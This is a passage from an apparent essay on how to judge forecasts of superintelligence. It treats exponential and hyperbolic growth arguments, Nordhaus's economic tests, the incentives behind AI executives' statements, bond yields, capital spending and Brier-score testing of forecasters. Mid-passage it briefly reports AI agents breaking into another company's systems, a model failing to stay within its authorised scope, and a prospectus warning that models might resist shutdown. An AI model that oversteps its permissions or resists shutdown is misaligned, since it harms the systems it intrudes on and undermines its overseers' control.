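The factor e^(g·s) doesn't depend on *t*, so the later stretch of the curve is the earlier stretch multiplied by a constant, and the two look identical once the vertical axis is rescaled. If a quantity doubles every two years, a chart that ends in 1990 shows it at about a thousandth of its final height in 1970, and the line then appears to shoot upwards. On a chart that ends in 2020, the year 1990 lies in the flat part, and the line appears to shoot upwards just before 2020. Philip Winston's drawings, which Kelly added to the essay, show the same thing by extending a curve ten years at a time.

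Kelly also discussed one of Kurzweil's charts, "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line. The line stopped about thirty years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening at that moment. Kelly concluded that people at almost any date in history could have drawn the same chart and reached the same conclusion about their own time.

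Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, correctly called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis was logarithmic. Suppose the wait after each event is a tenth of how long ago that event happened. The wait would be about five weeks after an event one year ago and less than two and a half hours after an event yesterday. Extending the line therefore puts ever more turning points in the last few days before whatever date is taken as the present.

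But a chart that covers millions of years also can't date a future singularity to within decades. If the events were converging on a date forty years from now, an event from a million years ago would be 1,000,040 years from that date, which on the chart would look the same as 1,000,000. Kurzweil said the chart's only purpose was to show that evolution had sped up. Even that is uncertain, because people who list important events tend to remember more of the recent ones.

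Kurzweil agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but replied that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 to 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later it grew at the same rate from 10 million to 20 million to 40 million, and this changed the world. He had meant "singularity" to suggest the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, rather than a point where anything becomes infinite.

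Kelly's objection therefore defeats forecasts based on the shape of an exponential curve, but not forecasts based on when the curve reaches a particular level. Kurzweil put the hardware needed to simulate a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, while the economist William Nordhaus cites about 10¹⁸. If computing speed doubles every eighteen months, this hundredfold disagreement shifts the date by only ten years.

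It is much harder to show that reaching that level of computing power would have the predicted effect. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022, which did not in itself produce a human-level mind. Kurzweil had treated software as a separate problem, and expected scientists to work out the principles behind several hundred brain regions by about 2026. Neuroscientists haven't come close, although AI has advanced a great deal by other methods.

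When Kelly republished the essay about twenty years later, a reader objected that steady growth can still lead to a sudden change in how things are organised, as when water cools smoothly and then freezes. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had confused such a phase transition with an intelligence explosion, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". A smooth curve doesn't rule that out, but nobody can use the curve to predict when the transition will come without knowing the level of growth that would trigger it.

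### Growth that does have an end date

Some quantities grow faster in percentage terms as they get larger. A simple equation for this is

```
dx/dt = a · x^(1+b)
```

where *x* is the quantity and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate, g = a·x^b. If *b* is 0, the growth rate never changes and the growth is exponential. If *b* is greater than 0, the growth rate rises with *x*, and the growth is called hyperbolic.

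To find the end date, consider x^(−b), which shrinks as *x* grows. Under this equation it falls by a·b every year. It therefore reaches zero, which means that *x* becomes infinite, after x^(−b)/(a·b) years. Since a·x^b is the current growth rate *g*, the time left is

```
1 / (b · g)
```

With *g* = 2% and *b* = 1, the quantity becomes infinite after 50 years. It first doubles after 25 years and is then growing at 4% a year. The next two doublings take 12.5 and 6.25 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 50 years. At a constant 2% a year, every doubling would take about 35 years.

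Kelly's objection doesn't work against a hyperbolic curve. An observer who arrives 25 years later, measures a growth rate of 4% and repeats the calculation will find 25 years left and so arrive at the same date. The difficulty is showing that growth is hyperbolic and will stay so. The answer is also sensitive to *b*, since halving *b* to 0.5 doubles the first observer's estimate from 50 years to 100.

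The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of it had grown faster than exponentially. The human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Economists explain this by saying that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Christiano accepted that growth rates could not rise forever, but wanted to know whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year before they stopped rising.

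In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to about two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated in *Science* that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Annual population growth peaked at a little over 2% later in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, so about 8.3 billion people were alive on that date. Extra food and wealth had stopped producing extra people because richer families chose to have fewer children. Those who expect AI to restart the acceleration argue that AIs doing research, unlike human researchers, could be multiplied by spending more money.

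Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits a different pattern to two million years of world output, in which hunting, farming and industry are successive periods of exponential growth. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 6 to 15 years under industry, depending on the fit. Each period grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that another period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. The evidence is weak because the pattern contains only two transitions.

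In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that history is unstable and that steady growth may not be the natural state of an economy, rather than as a literal forecast.

Both models fit the data on the distant past well, but much of that data is guesswork. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that estimates of output and population before modern times are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. Growth might have been slow and irregular for thousands of years and then jumped once, with the industrial revolution. Data on the recent past are more reliable, and they fit hyperbolic growth badly. World output has more than quadrupled since 1970. With *b*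 = 1, its growth rate should have more than quadrupled too, but growth has slowed since the 1960s.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improving AI systems would not keep improving at an accelerating rate. One reason he gives is that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips, for example, takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical limits eventually apply, and that a large increase in hardware or data may bring only a small increase in intelligence.

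The example of chips shows that discoveries get harder, but not whether AI systems would multiply fast enough to compensate. The quantity *r* in the model by Chan and colleagues measures this, and their central estimates were above 1. Thorstad's argument is stronger against forecasts that need the acceleration to last a long time. A hyperbolic curve with *b* = 1 that starts at 2% a year reaches a growth rate of 20% after 45 years, when the economy is ten times its original size. If a limit stopped it there, output would not become infinite, but the world would still have changed enormously.

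### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) used the same rate, 20% a year, to define an economic singularity, and asked what economic statistics would show if one were coming. His answer depends on how easily computers, software and other "information capital" can replace everything else, especially labour.

Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using more than 10% more of it relative to labour, they will spend a growing share of their money on computing. Economists then say that the elasticity of substitution is above 1. If it is below 1, the share shrinks, and computers can become almost free without affecting the economy much, because it still needs scarce workers and materials. In Nordhaus's model, output grows at the rate

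```
α × (growth in quality of capital + growth in quantity of capital) + (1 − α) × growth in labour
```

where α is capital's share of income. With an elasticity above 1, α rises towards 1. Since the economy uses part of its output to make more capital, growth then feeds on itself. In one simulation, with capital improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. The growth rate in this model rises without limit but doesn't become infinite on any particular date, so it belongs to neither the exponential nor the hyperbolic kind.

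Nordhaus first looked at what consumers buy. If they spent more and more of their money on goods whose prices were falling fast, average growth would rise. Data on 89 categories of American spending since 1929 showed a slight tendency the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on production:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
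|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall, then almost no change | Negative |
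| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, which would suggest that statistics miss improvements in computing | No broad increase | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital received about 80% of income. Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share and found that it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity "is not near". *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Nordhaus's 2021 paper, also says he concluded that it would not come before 2100.

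Two of the six tests look for faster productivity growth, so the six are not independent evidence. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* grouped them into two kinds of evidence. He agreed that both counted against a singularity soon, and thought such economic arguments would probably leave his probability of one by 2100 below 50%. A probability of 40%, for example, would still be twice Davidson's 20% prior for AGI by the same year.

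Nordhaus's data end between 2012 and 2015, before the current AI boom, but capital's share has kept rising since then. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of income in the non-farm business sector fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving about 46% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would take another 72 years to reach 80%, so the projected date is still close to 2100.

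The projection assumes that the trend won't accelerate, which people who expect superintelligence dispute. Nordhaus explains why AI might break with the past. Replacing two pilots with one doubles the output per pilot, he writes, but replacing the last pilot makes it infinite. A superintelligence could likewise do without workers, rather than making them more productive as steam and electricity did.

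He also expected the change to "flash warning signals" early enough for people to prepare. That is reasonable if AI replaces labour over several decades, because investment and capital's share of income would rise along the way. Flat productivity would be surprising if such a singularity were twenty years off, so seeing it should considerably lower the odds of one. But if AI systems took over AI research inside a few companies and improved a great deal within a year, national statistics might show almost nothing beforehand. Flat productivity would then be nearly as probable with an intelligence explosion a year away as with none coming, so seeing it should barely change the odds.

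## What forecasters gain or lose by what they say

If AI systems did take over AI research inside a few companies, the people running those companies would know long before it appeared in national statistics. They also have the most to gain from being believed. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A statement that raised the share price by 1% would add about $1.5 billion to those stakes.

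### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it commits them to nothing, and listeners can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more but wants a different outcome.

In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It could stand for how much AI will change the world in the next ten years. Only the speaker sees the number. The listener hears a message and makes an estimate, which she wants to be as accurate as possible. The speaker wants her estimate to be too high by an amount *b*. If the truth is *t* and the estimate is *a*, their payoffs are

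```
listener: −(a − t)²
speaker:  −(a − t − b)²
```

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the listener believes any number she hears. A speaker who sees 0.5 will then say 0.6. If she learns to subtract 0.1, he will say 0.7, and so on, so she can't rely on exact numbers. But she can sometimes rely on rough ones. Let the speaker say "low" when the truth is below some cutoff *c* and "high" when it is above. The listener's best estimate is the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". A speaker who sees exactly *c* must have no reason to prefer either word, so the estimate he wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between the two:

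```
c + b = c/2 + 1/4
c = 1/2 − 2b
```

With *b* at 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, so the speaker says "high" 70% of the time. A third word, such as "medium", would work only if *b* were below 1/12. The cutoff falls to 0 when *b* reaches 0.25. At that bias or above, the speaker would say "high" whatever he saw, and the listener would ignore him. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which the message doesn't depend on the truth and has a likelihood ratio of 1. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that babbling is always an equilibrium, even when the two want nearly the same thing. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to make his messages informative, so she is right to ignore them.

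Suppose unprecedented change means a number above 0.8, which has a prior probability of 20%. Hearing "high" from a speaker with a bias of 0.1 raises the probability to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Hearing "low" reduces it to zero. An enthusiast who says progress is disappointing therefore gives the listener much more information than one who says it is going well.

The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes how a second round can convey some information at biases up to 1/√8, about 0.35, if a lottery that neither side controls determines whether the conversation continues.

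A person raising money may want the highest possible estimate, whatever the truth is, rather than one that is slightly too high. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that talk conveys nothing if all speakers want the same response, so sellers can't use cheap talk to convey the quality of their own products. Wolitzky describes an exception for a seller who has two products and earns the same from either. The buyer can believe the seller about which one is better, and in Wolitzky's example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI executive who always wants more investment might also be believable when he says that AI will learn accounting before plumbing, unless his company sells accounting software and would gain from the claim.

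### The charge that superintelligence is marketing

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls predictions of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which Noema published in December 2025, he argues that warnings of catastrophe make AI executives look like humanity's indispensable guardians, and that the promise of a last invention excuses their companies from ordinary questions about profit. In his view, both draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He argues that AGI always seems to be five to twenty years off because that is near enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to put off accountability.

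Salvaggio is less direct. He brings up Anthropic's planned share sale right after mentioning METR's assessment of the company's progress, and calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious simply because the excitement is so intense while definitions of AGI are "all over the map".

If the charge is right, the executives' forecasts are uninformative, though not necessarily false. But it explains their forecasts better than those of the people they got the idea from. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea through Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, none of whom had an AI company to sell. He answers that politics and commerce distorted their ideas, and that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement paid for research on the danger and helped believers get into government. The second point is fair, since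 people without shares in an AI company can have incentives too. But it doesn't explain why the philanthropists spent the money, and the simplest explanation is that they believed the argument.

A company with a purely commercial motive is also more likely to boast about its product than to warn of extinction. O'Sullivan would say that such warnings advertise the product's power, but a company can advertise power without mentioning extinction, and most do.

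Sceptics have stakes as well. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of AI, and its investors will profit if he is right that language models are a dead end. A commentator who has called AI overhyped for ten years would lose readers and be embarrassed if he changed his mind. Hyperdimensional (2026), a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, distinguishes "weak recursion", in which people use a technology to make more of it, from "strong recursion", in which a technology plans and builds its successor by itself. He finds ample evidence of the first at Anthropic and almost none of the second. He also opposes banning the use of AI in AI research. He writes that the views are his own, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors and would suffer if governments restricted such research. OpenAI also gains when people think that AI is advancing quickly, so it isn't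 clear in which direction his job would bias him.

The cheap-talk model also works in reverse, for a speaker who wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low. He says "low" 70% of the time and "high" only when the truth is above 0.7. When he says "high", the probability that the truth is above 0.8 rises from 20% to 67%. A sceptic's concessions are therefore the most useful part of his argument. Hyperdimensional, for example, concedes that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anyone has yet seen.

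### Acts that cost something

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to statements that the listener can verify. In between are statements that the speaker can fake only at some loss. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* considers speakers who can also throw money away to show that they mean what they say. Such a sacrifice is informative only if a person who didn't believe the forecast would be less likely to make the sacrifice.

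To exclude the financial motive, we can look at what people forecast before they had it. In December 2009 Shane Legg wrote on his blog that he expected roughly human-level AI around 2028, with 2025 the most likely year. He co-founded DeepMind the following year, so his shares in it can't have influenced the forecast. He might have hoped to attract backers, but a little-read blog would have been a poor way to do it.

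People who expect human-level AI soon are much more likely to found a company to build it than people who expect it in 2200, and such a forecast may well have led to the founding of DeepMind. If 5% of researchers had expected it soon, and only they had founded companies, every founder would sincerely believe the forecast whether or not it was right. In that case, a listener could confirm that the heads of AI companies are sincere and still learn almost nothing about when human-level AI will arrive.

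Staff have also risked or given up money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. In September 2026, NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. A public resignation brings attention, which is valuable to anyone who wants to write or campaign about AI. That seems a weak explanation for Kokotajlo's refusal, because he could have signed, kept the money and found a quieter way to be influential.

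These departures are good evidence of what two people believed but weaker evidence about AI, because large companies employ many people with strong opinions. If each of 3,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm during a year for reasons unrelated to the real danger, there would be a 95% chance of at least one such resignation. Departures would be more informative if the best-informed staff began leaving at several times the usual rate, or if those who left had previously been calm.

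The losses from OpenAI's pauses fell on the company rather than on a person. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped more work on its most capable models in September, after further incidents. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

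All of this has an ordinary commercial explanation. A company whose product has just broken into another company's systems has to worry about lawsuits and regulators, whether or not it believes AI will transform the human condition. Calling a model too dangerous to release also brings free publicity. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue had reached $50 billion a year. That is nearly $2 billion every two weeks, but the August pause must have cost much less because OpenAI went on selling its existing models. Shelving a finished model probably cost more than the pause.

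The pauses suggest that OpenAI believed its agents could cause serious damage and that it couldn't yet control them well enough. But people who hold the normal technology view can believe this too, so the pauses are very weak evidence about whether superintelligence is coming.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus, and buyers can sue if it contains a false or misleading statement that matters to the investment. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown. The risk section fills 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI, fills 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks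 spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The threat of a lawsuit makes this weaker evidence than it first appears. Shareholders sue when a company hides a risk that later costs them money, but rarely when it lists a risk that never materialises. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to list extinction as a risk even if nobody there expected it. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

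Claims in the filing that would attract investors are more informative, since the company can get into trouble for overstating them. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic disclosed in an amended version that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Even with "may", the statement would be misleading if Anthropic's researchers thought the threshold was years away. The statement could also be self-interested, since buyers of the shares hope for faster progress and a vague threshold is easy to claim to be near. Even taken at face value, it concerns the speed of research at one company and falls well short of a forecast of superintelligence.

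In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing and mentioned existential risk only briefly. By his account, the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. Two months earlier, Amodei had warned in public that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet.

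Mowshowitz's reading suggests that Anthropic emphasized speed to investors and toned down the danger while it was raising a record sum. If warnings of catastrophe were mainly a way to raise money, Anthropic should have made them most prominent then. This counts against O'Sullivan's account of the warnings, but not against his account of the promises. However, lawyers prefer dull language, so the difference in tone may not reveal much about what Anthropic's founders think will persuade investors.

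Budgets are harder to fake than letters to shareholders. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that a draft of the prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. O'Sullivan, who calls the company's safety work "theatre", could cite that small share as evidence. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might also devote only 6% to safety if it thought that falling behind less careful rivals would be worse, or that its safety researchers couldn't make use of more computing power.

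### What interest rates imply

People who trade bonds lose money when they are wrong, so bond prices should depend less on reputation and salesmanship. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates can be used to forecast transformative AI.

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect to be dead have less reason to save too. A standard formula combines the two:

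```
real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly risk of extinction
```

Here γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consuming less now and more later. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 20% gives 21%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would add five percentage points to the rate. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, these effects apply even to US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

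Real interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low in 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over those decades, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

These large numbers assume that savers are certain. Suppose instead that they give a probability *p* to the possibility that, before a thirty-year bond is repaid, AI will either kill them or make them so rich that the repayment hardly matters. The bond is useful to them only if neither happens, so its price falls by the fraction *p*. Its yearly yield then rises by

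```
−ln(1 − p) / 30
```

That is 0.7 percentage points if *p* is 20%, 2.3 points if it is 50%, and 7.7 points if it is 90%. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors didn't think transformative AI was nearly certain. They are poor evidence about whether investors gave it a 20% chance or none, because government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move long-term rates by 0.7 points.

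The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds rose from about 1.5% at the start of 2023 to about 2.5% at the end of 2025. If AI were the only cause and investors had previously ignored it, a one-point rise would mean that they now gave transformative AI a probability of at least 26%. But US government debt also grew quickly in those years, and companies were borrowing to build data centres. Both would push up rates even if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On the simplest reading of the formula, investors responded to new models by expecting less growth or less danger. They may also have become less sure about the future and saved more as a precaution, an effect that the formula leaves out.

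Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only provided more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them later. If it provided something new and expensive, such as a treatment that added fifty healthy years, people might save as much as they could to afford it, and rates could fall. The extinction half of the argument also assumes that people would behave rather strangely, since someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe will most likely still have to repay a loan.

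It's also unclear who would correct the market if it were wrong. An investor who is sure that AI will cause a boom can bet on higher interest rates, but may wait years for others to agree, and would collect the winnings when everyone was already rich and extra money mattered less. An investor who correctly expects extinction can't collect at all. Professional traders therefore have less reason to study this question than to study next month's inflation, and if few of them study it, interest rates are a weak forecast of what AI will do.

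### What capital spending implies

Spending on AI looks like a bet on something extraordinary. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate.

However, its revenue had grown by 45% in those three months. Even at 45% a year, it would exceed $400 billion within five years, and the commitments would look affordable. That would require a very popular product, which is consistent with the normal technology view. British railway companies spent about 7% of national income on construction in 1847, and many of their investors lost money on a technology that was useful and ordinary.

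An investor doesn't need to think superintelligence is likely, either. A $100 stake that has a 15% chance of paying $1,000, and otherwise pays nothing, is worth $150 on average. Two investors can buy the same shares even if one expects superintelligence and the other expects a successful software company. Some of the money also comes from suppliers. Khaleej Times lists Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC as the buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. These companies may have been supporting a customer or partner as much as making a forecast.

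The timing of Anthropic's spending on computing does not show whether the company expects an intelligence explosion soon. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036, which averages $0.9 billion a month. It will pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month under agreements that run into 2029. The larger payments come early, as they would if Anthropic expected an intelligence explosion within two years, because computing now would be worth far more to it than computing in 2035. But they would also come early if customers wanted more of Claude than Anthropic could supply.

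Share prices are no better at distinguishing the two views. In early October, prospective investors had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. After technology shares fell on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, The Paypers reports. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's faster progress the same day. If these investors had been pricing in an intelligence explosion, one might have expected the assessment to matter more to them than the fall in technology shares.

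### Private and public statements

Researchers have compared tobacco and oil companies' public statements with their internal documents. In 1963 a lawyer for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the company's chief executive and the heads of six other tobacco companies told Congress they believed it was not. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from ExxonMobil. About 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but 81% of the company's newspaper advertisements on the subject expressed doubt.

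If AI companies' warnings are marketing, we should see the opposite pattern, with alarm in public and calm in private. The best evidence would be in documents the company uses to make decisions, such as revenue forecasts, hiring plans and office leases. If an executive predicts superintelligence by 2030 while the finance department plans for steady growth and a larger headquarters in 2035, either the executive doesn't believe the prediction or the finance department hasn't been told to plan for it.

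A few private documents are already public because Musk sued OpenAI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk about the danger of an "AGI dictatorship". The founders evidently discussed superintelligence in private much as they did in public, years before they had a product to sell. But Musk was rich, was known to fear AI, and gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, so even these emails were partly fundraising. They may also be unrepresentative, because the two sides in a lawsuit choose which documents to put before the court.

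A complete archive could show whether people who forecast superintelligence believe their own forecasts, but not whether those forecasts are right. Exxon's private forecasts mattered because they were accurate as well as sincere. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 and found that 63 to 83% correctly predicted how much the world would warm.

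## Whether a test can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one

Exxon's scientists had forecast temperatures for particular years, so others could check the forecasts once those years had passed. Forecasts about AI more often come as probabilities, and a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, 70% may still have been right. A tester needs many forecasts from her and a rule for scoring them.

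### The Brier score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score, after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, the tester counts an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all the questions. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

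The score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability *p*, but says *q*, expects to score

```
p(1 − p) + (q − p)²
```

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and announces q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². He can't change the first term, but he can make the second zero by announcing what he believes. An executive who believed there was a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2035 and announced 60% would add 0.16 to his expected penalty, but he might accept that if he thought the announcement would raise his company's share price.

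A forecaster can also get a good score just by answering easy questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the difficulty of the questions from the forecaster's skill. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of the result. The tester puts all the questions that received the same probability into one group and finds how often the events in that group happened. Then

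```
Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = average of (frequency in group − stated probability)²
resolution        = average of (frequency in group − overall frequency)²
uncertainty       = overall frequency × (1 − overall frequency)
```

where the averages run over questions, so large groups count for more. Calibration error is zero if events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster used. Resolution is zero if events happen equally often in every group, which means that the forecaster's numbers did nothing to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. The warden who reported every evening that there would be no flood had a Brier score of 0.0001, but only because floods were so rare. His resolution was zero.

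Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, and 30 happen. Ann gives every event a 30% chance. Beth gives 30 events an 80% chance, and 24 of them happen. She gives the other 70 about an 8.6% chance, and 6 of them happen. Carl divides the events as Beth does, but gives the first group a 100% chance and the second 0%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
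|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Beth | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.103 |
| Carl | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Ann and Beth are both perfectly calibrated, but only Beth has told her listeners anything about which events to expect. Carl is overconfident but still much more useful than Ann.

Listeners can also correct Carl's miscalibration. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, they can read his next "70%" as 40%. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that someone who keeps making this correction from past days alone will in the long run beat the forecaster's Brier score by his whole calibration error, whatever the weather does. Listeners can't improve Ann's forecasts this way, because those forecasts don't help them sort her questions into more and less likely ones. Foster and Hart therefore treat the ability to sort events as the sign of expertise,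 and recommend testing experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

Resolution can also overstate how much a forecaster knows. The formula compares the forecaster with someone who knows only the overall frequency, which Siegert considers a poor comparison when events follow a trend. He tested forecasts of European summer temperatures with a related score. Their resolution fell by almost half when he compared them with a simple projection from the previous summer instead of the long-run average. AI benchmark scores also tend to rise over time, so a forecaster who merely extends last year's trend may look well informed compared with someone who knows only the overall frequency.

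A short record can inflate a forecaster's resolution. If he never uses the same probability twice, every group contains one question and has a frequency of 0% or 100%. His resolution is then the highest possible, even if he chose his probabilities at random. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that, for this sort of reason, the parts of the score calculated from a sample overstate how good the forecasts could become.

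The tester should also choose the scoring rule beforehand. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) constructed two perfectly calibrated sets of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another rule that also rewards honesty.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Ann had to know that about 30% of the events would happen. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be well calibrated in the long run without knowing even that. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

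The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent who controls the weather, whom Hart calls the rainmaker, could make any fixed rule look bad. The rainmaker could work out each forecast in advance, send rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 percentage points away from what happens on the days it is used. If the forecaster leaves the forecast partly to chance, the rainmaker has to choose the weather without knowing what the forecast will be.

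Hart's proof treats this as a game. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any use of dice, he could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 10% and announce it. Over enough days, his forecasts would closely match the observed frequencies of rain. He therefore has a good reply to any strategy he knows.

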